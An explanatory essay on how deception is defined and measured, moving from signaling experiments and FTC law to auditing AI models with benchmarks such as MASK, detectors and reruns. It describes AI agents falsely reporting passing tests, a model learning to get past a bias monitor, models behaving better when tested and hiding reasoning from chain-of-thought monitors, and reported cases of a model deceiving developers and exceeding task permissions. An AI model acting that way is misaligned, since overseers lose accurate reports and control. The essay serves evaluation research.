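People lied less when the lie would cost the receiver more, and lied more when they themselves would gain more. Across all versions, 78 percent of receivers chose the option that the message recommended. If receivers followed lies as often as true messages, about 22 percent of the lies failed to get the choice the sender wanted. The senders of those failed lies made the same false statement as the senders who succeeded, and had the same incentive.

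The messages also show that a token can succeed in deceiving even when its type carries little information. In the last version, slightly more than half of the messages were false, so a calibrated receiver would have learned almost nothing from them and had no good reason to follow them. Most lies could still succeed because receivers didn't know the payoffs or how often senders lied, and never found out what the other option would have earned them. The jays and babblers are better able to stop responding because they hear such calls repeatedly.

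Matthias Sutter pointed out in 2009 that a sender who expects disbelief can deceive by recommending the option that is better for the receiver. He ran a similar experiment with individuals and teams, and asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose. Many had sent the true message expecting the receiver not to follow it, which Sutter classed as deception.

By the success-verb argument, a true message meant to be disbelieved is only an attempt at deception until the receiver disbelieves it. If receivers followed such messages as often as Gneezy's did, the attempt would fail nearly four times in five, and the receiver would end up with the better option. The record of messages and choices would then contain only a true statement that someone believed, so neither the attempt nor its failure would be visible. Sutter could identify senders who attempted this because he asked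 them what they expected. But expecting disbelief is not conclusive evidence of an attempt to deceive, since a sender may prefer honesty even when she thinks nobody will believe her.

### A legal test that does not require success

Under United States law, the Federal Trade Commission can find a statement deceptive without showing that it misled a consumer or that the company meant it to. The Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception requires that a representation, omission or practice be "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". It must also be material, which means likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product.

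Under this test, the Commission judges a single advertisement by how a class of people is likely to respond to it. If a company aims the advertisement at a particular group, such as children or the seriously ill, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A claim that would mislead few adults may therefore be deceptive when the audience is children, even if a particular child who sees it is not fooled.

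The test also covers honest mistakes, because it does not depend on intention or function. Artiga and Paternotte would reject it as a definition of deception because it doesn't distinguish deception from error. But consumers need protection from a false claim about a medicine whether or not the seller believes it, and a regulator that had to wait for a victim would often act too late.

Under this test, a false recommendation in Gneezy's game would count as deceptive even if the receiver ignored it, because most receivers followed such messages. Sutter's strategic truths would not count as deceptive if most receivers took them at face value, even though the senders were trying to deceive.

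## Auditing AI outputs one at a time or as a pattern

Suppose an AI coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, finishes a task and reports "All tests passed" when two of them failed. To decide whether the report was deceptive, an auditor can examine the report itself, the agent's other reports, or the person who read it.

A log of the run is enough to show that the report was false and to correct it. But the log may not show why the agent claimed success. The agent may have made an honest mistake because a faulty test program returned a passing result.

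The auditor needs the agent's reports on many tasks to tell a lie from a mistake. The facts have to vary, so that the tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and so do the incentives. On some tasks a false report might benefit the agent, because a grader gives credit for whatever work the agent claims to have finished, and on others it might not.

Whether the report misled anyone depends on its reader. One programmer reruns the tests before she uses the code, while another relies on the report. The auditor therefore has to specify a reader and find out what that reader believed before and after reading it.

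### Rerunning the sender

An auditor can restore a model's prompt and files and run it again, whereas biologists can't return a monkey to exactly the same situation. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditor can repeat the run many times and measure how often a given output occurs. The auditor can also change one fact or one incentive and keep everything else the same.

Suppose an auditor runs the coding agent on 100 tasks where the tests pass and 100 where they fail. It reports success on all of the first 100 and on 12 of the others. These frequencies estimate the agent's signaling probabilities. If tests fail on one task in five in ordinary use, Bayes's rule gives

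P(fail | "passed") = (0.2 × 0.12) / (0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.029

A false report therefore lowers a calibrated reader's estimate of the probability of failure from 20 percent to 2.9 percent. An agent that lied more often would mislead such a reader less with each lie, as with the alarm calls.

The auditor has to get the prior, one failure in five, from records of ordinary use, because the reruns don't supply it. The 12 percent may not apply to tasks unlike the ones tested, which is the reference class problem again. Each new version of the model is a new sender, so the auditor has to re-estimate the probabilities.

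The auditor also has to decide which outputs count as the same signal. A monkey has only a few calls, but a language model can report success in many ways and rarely repeats the exact wording. Suppose "Everything is green now" appears once in the 200 runs, after the tests failed. An auditor who treats this wording as a separate signal would find that it occurs only when tests fail, and would therefore count a false report as completely informative.

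Grouping reports by what they claim avoids this absurdity but leaves borderline cases. Suppose the agent writes "This should now work as expected" on another 20 of the failing tasks. If the auditor counts that as a claim of success, the agent's rate of false reports is 32 percent; otherwise it is 12 percent. The rate therefore means little unless the auditor also publishes the grouping rule.

### Definitions written for AI systems

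Skyrms defined deception by benefit instead of intention so that his definition could cover fireflies, and several definitions of AI deception also use benefit instead of intention. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts Searcy and Nowicki's definition for animal signals. Under this definition, an untrue signal is deceptive only if the human receiver's response benefits the AI; otherwise it is an error. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), which studies models through signaling games, also leaves out intent. It defines deception as a misrepresentation that can bring about some behavior in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Because of the word "can", the definition seems to include failed attempts.

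Benefits to a language model are harder to identify than benefits to a monkey. A false report may have raised the agent's score during training, but the finished copy that a programmer uses may no longer receive any score. On an etiological account, if training rewarded earlier false reports because they misled a grader, later ones have the function of misleading even when they bring the model no benefit.

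Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, build on the same biological tradition. They classify a single signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief differs from the sender's own belief.

A lie that the receiver rejects fails the definition's third condition, because the receiver then believes what the sender believes. If the receiver acts on the lie, it can count as deception even if the sender gains nothing, since a potential gain is enough.

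The third condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, not with the facts. If the agent wrongly believes the tests failed and reports that they passed, the programmer gets a true belief, but the report can still be deceptive. Chen and colleagues want to avoid attributing intentions to models, but applying this condition requires knowing what the model believes, which may be as hard to establish as what it intends.

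Like Skyrms's definition, theirs shifts from a single signal to a pattern. The three conditions apply to one signal, but Chen and colleagues require a pattern when they separate deception from hallucination, in which a model that lacks the information fabricates content. If a fabricated reference happens to impress a user, they call it an incidentally beneficial error. They call it deception only if the model meets further conditions that an auditor can't check by reading one answer: it must produce such falsehoods more often when they bring a benefit, do so repeatedly in similar contexts, and thereby influence what receivers believe and do.

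*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of how the players' decisions and the facts affect one another. In its example, player S is usually strong and occasionally weak. S either defends or retreats, and player T, who can't see how strong S is, then decides whether to attack. S does best by always defending, and T does best by attacking only if S retreats. The paper determines what S intends by comparing S's policy with the honest one of retreating when weak. If T were certain not to attack, S would be content with the honest policy. S therefore always defends in order to prevent an attack, so S intends to prevent it.

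This test applies to a policy in a particular game, compared with a particular alternative. An auditor could try it on the coding agent by guaranteeing full credit whatever the agent reports. If the false reports stop, the agent was making them for the credit. But an agent can intend to influence someone without misleading them. S always defends, so its defending carries no information, and a calibrated T is as uncertain about S's strength as before.

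In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something, so a failed attempt counts. They want to label individual transcripts but argue that a label depends on what the model would have done in other circumstances. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, a learned habit is more likely.

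The same ambiguity arises for a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues say the model might have been planning to conceal its bias or might have acquired a reflex, and they think the reflex is more likely. A comparable experiment for the coding agent would be to tell it that the programmer is about to rerun the tests. An agent that lies to be believed would then have a reason to stop, while one acting on reflex would probably continue.

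### What the published measures count

The MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) benchmark compares a model's statements with its own beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 1,500 prompts that pressure a model to say something false, for example in a press statement. They then asked the model about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. They treated consistent answers as the model's belief. They counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie, but did not count an evasive answer as one.

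To compare statements worded differently, a second language model labels each one by the answer it gives to a fixed question, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 percent. "Some people say" counts as no answer, and "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a definite one. On 150 hand-labeled examples, the model's labels matched the human ones 86.4 percent of the time. That may be good enough to compare models with very different rates, but roughly one label in seven is open to dispute.

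Ren and colleagues list MASK lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but did not lie less, so the benchmark measures more than knowledge. A lie counts whether or not anyone would believe it, because MASK doesn't measure a receiver's beliefs. Ren and colleagues also assume intent to mislead instead of testing for it, since the prompts describe situations where a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. The benchmark doesn't cover deception by omission.

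Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, start from the listener instead. They had language models play both sides of a conversation, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and estimated the listener's beliefs about several facts. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(listener's total error at the end − total error at the start) / number of speaker's utterances

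Belief misalignment is scored over the whole conversation, so true and false statements can cancel out. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a house is large and a 50 percent chance that it has a garage. The seller falsely says it is large and truthfully says it has a garage, and the buyer raises both estimates to 90 percent. The error about size rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the error about the garage falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The total error is 1.0 before and after, so belief misalignment is zero even though the buyer believed a lie. A lie that the listener rejects doesn't raise the score either.

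Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of the utterances that a language model judged deceptive. This is some evidence that people think of deception in terms of its effect. However, the work's best-known result, that models deceive in about 26 percent of dialogue turns, matches the average of the utterance counts over the four tasks, and belief misalignment could not have produced it because that measure doesn't count turns.

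Abdulhai and colleagues also report an average belief misalignment of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unscaled measure is negative when a conversation leaves the listener better informed. If the rescaling is linear and covers the measure's full range, 0.5 means no change, and 0.41 would mean that listeners ended up closer to the truth on average.

They also used the measure in training. In the house-viewing task, penalizing belief misalignment reduced it to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model, but average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. The listener was simulated and trusting. A suspicious human buyer would believe less, so the same seller would score as less deceptive.

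Developers publish some of these measures in system cards or model cards, which are safety reports for new models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines deception as the rate at which the model knowingly makes false statements that it intends others to accept as true, and measures it on a modified version of MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic follows Ren and colleagues in computing honesty as one minus the share of lies, Mythos Preview lied on 4.6 percent of the prompts, and a model could score well by evading every question.

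These rates are much lower than those of 2025, but comparing developers is risky when one of them has modified the test. A developer may also correct its own figure. The changelog of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a correction to the MASK result five days after publication.

| Definition or measure | What it judges | Reported figures | Whether a failed attempt counts |
|---|---|---|---|
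| Chen and colleagues | one signal, plus a pattern to rule out error | none | no, if the receiver disbelieves it |
| *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* | a policy compared with an alternative | none | intention does not depend on success each time |
| Smith and colleagues | one transcript, with evidence from altered versions | none | yes |
| Ren and colleagues | one statement against the model's belief, averaged over prompts | lie rates of 26.6 to 63.0 percent | yes |
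| Abdulhai and colleagues | a simulated listener's beliefs over a conversation | average of 0.41 | no |

### Tests with nobody to deceive

In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but wrote the reply as a scene in a story, describing the agent's rigid posture and unflinching gaze. MASK would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation, and an author doesn't lie to her readers by writing a character who lies.

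Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from the MASK benchmark looked like ones they would meet in real use. Most of the models judged most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI or AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that asking about realism can itself suggest that a prompt is artificial, so the answers don't show what the models assumed while they were responding. Ren and colleagues, who built MASK, had tried to avoid obviously fictional prompts. They also found that GPT-4o, when asked afterwards without the pressure to lie, agreed with 83.6 percent of their labels for whether it had lied.

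A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They conclude that the instruction had probably changed its belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was a mistake the experimenters caused, even though it contradicted Gemini's outputs elsewhere.

In some tests, the victim exists only in the simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the company's standard safeguards off. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive developers,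 but all of the activity was simulated. Under a definition that requires a deceived person, none of the runs involved deception.

A standard that doesn't require deception to succeed, such as the Federal Trade Commission's, is more useful for tests like these. The Institute noted that Astra's awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of its behavior, but said the model had still failed to follow the evaluation's instructions. That judgment holds even if Astra never expected to fool anyone. However, it is about whether the model followed instructions, and the attack rate does not measure how often the model was deceptive.

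Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation*, a blog post about a paper that OpenAI published in June 2026, describes how the company replays 1.3 million de-identified conversations through an unreleased model. The models almost never identify the conversations as tests, which makes the estimated frequencies more believable. But the original users don't see the new replies, so the method can't measure what those replies would have led them to believe.

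### Illustration 1: how often a flag is right

The numbers in this illustration and the next two are invented. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's outputs are deceptive, and that a detector flags 90 percent of these and 2 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900. The share of flags that are right is

90 / (90 + 198) = 0.31

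More than two-thirds of the flags are therefore wrong, although the detector classifies about 98 percent of all outputs correctly. Adding a second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the share of correct flags to 95 percent among outputs that both flag. But two detectors built from similar models will probably make many of the same mistakes.

The same detector can still give a good estimate of the overall rate. It flags 288 outputs in 10,000, or 2.88 percent, and the true rate follows from

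(0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

This works only if the auditor knows the detector's error rates precisely. If it really flags 2.5 percent of honest outputs, the same number of flags implies that only 0.43 percent of outputs are deceptive. Measuring the error rates requires outputs already known to be deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have suitable examples.

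The problem also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover more than deception. If the monitoring was equally accurate for both models and some flags were false alarms, the real cases fell by more than half. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so the monitoring may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior, which would also reduce the number of flags. It is unclear how much this affected the comparison, because OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which the company instructed it to do so.

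### Illustration 2: what 300 clean outputs show

Suppose an auditor checks 300 outputs chosen at random and finds no deception. If the true rate were 1 percent, the probability of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

If 1 percent of a model's outputs were deceptive, a random sample of 300 would contain no deceptive outputs just under 5 percent of the time. An auditor who finds none in such a sample can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. The upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of outputs checked, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 outputs, again with no deception found. At that rate, a model that produces a million outputs a day could still deceive a thousand times a day.

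The calculation assumes that the auditor would recognize every deceptive output. It also gives only an average over whatever people happen to ask. Suppose the model would gain from a false statement in only one output in 50. The sample then contains about 6 such outputs, and finding no lies among them is compatible with a lying rate as high as 39 percent in such cases. To learn how the model behaves when it would gain from lying, the auditor has to look for those cases or construct them.

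Constructed cases have the opposite weakness. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests around conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates don't represent average use. A later note in the Astra card adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A random sample and a set of hard cases therefore estimate different things, so the rate from one can't be used in place of the rate from the other.

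### Illustration 3: what one false claim shows

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model is deceptive and a 95 percent chance that it is merely error-prone. A deceptive model would make false claims 12 percent of the time when they pay, and an error-prone one 2 percent of the time. The auditor then sees one false claim in a case where it paid. The probability that the model is deceptive becomes

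(0.05 × 0.12) / (0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.24

One false claim makes the auditor much more suspicious, but the claim is still about three times as likely to have come from an error-prone model as from a deceptive one. If the model makes another false claim in a second independent test, the probability that it is deceptive rises to 65 percent, and a false claim in a third test raises it to 92 percent.

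True claims are evidence too. If the auditor runs 20 such tests and only one produces a false claim, the probability of deception is about 4 percent, slightly below where it started. Someone who saw only the false claim would put it at 24 percent. Collections of alarming transcripts can mislead in this way when they omit how many runs it took to find them.

An error-prone model might make more false claims on tasks where it has an incentive to lie because those tasks are harder. The auditor can check this by keeping the tasks the same and removing the incentive. Suppose the false claims fall from 24 in 200 runs to 4 in 200. That is a drop of 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and task difficulty can't explain the drop. If the rate stays at 12 percent, the model is probably unreliable or indifferent to the truth. An indifferent model might claim success because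 reports usually end that way.

### Correcting outputs and deciding about models

Harm comes from particular outputs, and it is the same whether or not the source was lying, as with a false claim about a medicine. An AI's good average record doesn't help a programmer who releases broken software because of one false report. She needs that report corrected at once, before anyone has established a pattern.

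A single output can occasionally be strong evidence of deception too. Smith and colleagues consider the label "deceptive" generally unambiguous when a model writes in its chain of thought that it will claim success so that nobody looks further. But they warn that chains of thought don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that more capable models may learn not to write such things down. A chain of thought that shows no sign of deception is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than a stated plan to deceive is of deception.

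But treating every false output as deception leads to the wrong repairs. Chen and colleagues recommend better data and calibration to address hallucination, but adversarial tests, causal experiments and governance measures to address deception. A developer who mistakes an unreliable test program for a dishonest agent may spend months training the agent without fixing the program. Patterns in the outputs help developers find the cause and predict what the model will do next.

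Auditing for patterns also has a weakness, because it relies on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. If the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, the measured rate of deception will be too low. A model that deceives only in a very rare situation is like the monkey that uses a trick once, since even many runs may never include that situation. An auditor who finds one suspicious output therefore has good reason to rerun the model in that exact situation, with and without the incentive to deceive.

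OpenAI relied on patterns in tests when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short partly in how it "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations.

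In this account, OpenAI didn't need to show that the model had deceived a user, or that any one inaccurate report was a lie. That seems right for a decision about release, because OpenAI had to predict how the model would report its work in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and inaccurate reports would have left users worse off whatever the cause. The phrase "more deceptive" is harder to assess, because outsiders don't have the evaluations, the rates or the rule for grouping outputs, and so can't tell whether the tests separated deception from careless reporting.

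xAI had set itself a numerical limit. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company's 2025 framework allowed deployment if a model's dishonesty rate on MASK was below one in two. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI then released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. It is reasonable to ask whether a test built around press statements and secret agents predicts how a coding model will behave. But a developer that raises the question only after the model has failed can excuse almost any result, and a coding model can mislead its users about its own work.

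Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use deceptive techniques with the "objective" or the "effect" of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A system can use a technique repeatedly, so an auditor would look at how the system is built and at its pattern of behavior over many conversations. The auditor doesn't have to prove a purpose, because the effect is enough.

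The word "objective" suggests that a failed attempt could count. But the same provision refers to techniques that cause someone to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Read literally, the provision excludes an attempt that changes nobody's decision. An auditor with only simulated conversations might therefore be able to show that a system's statements are likely to mislead, as the Federal Trade Commission requires, but not that the system breaches Article 5(1)(a).
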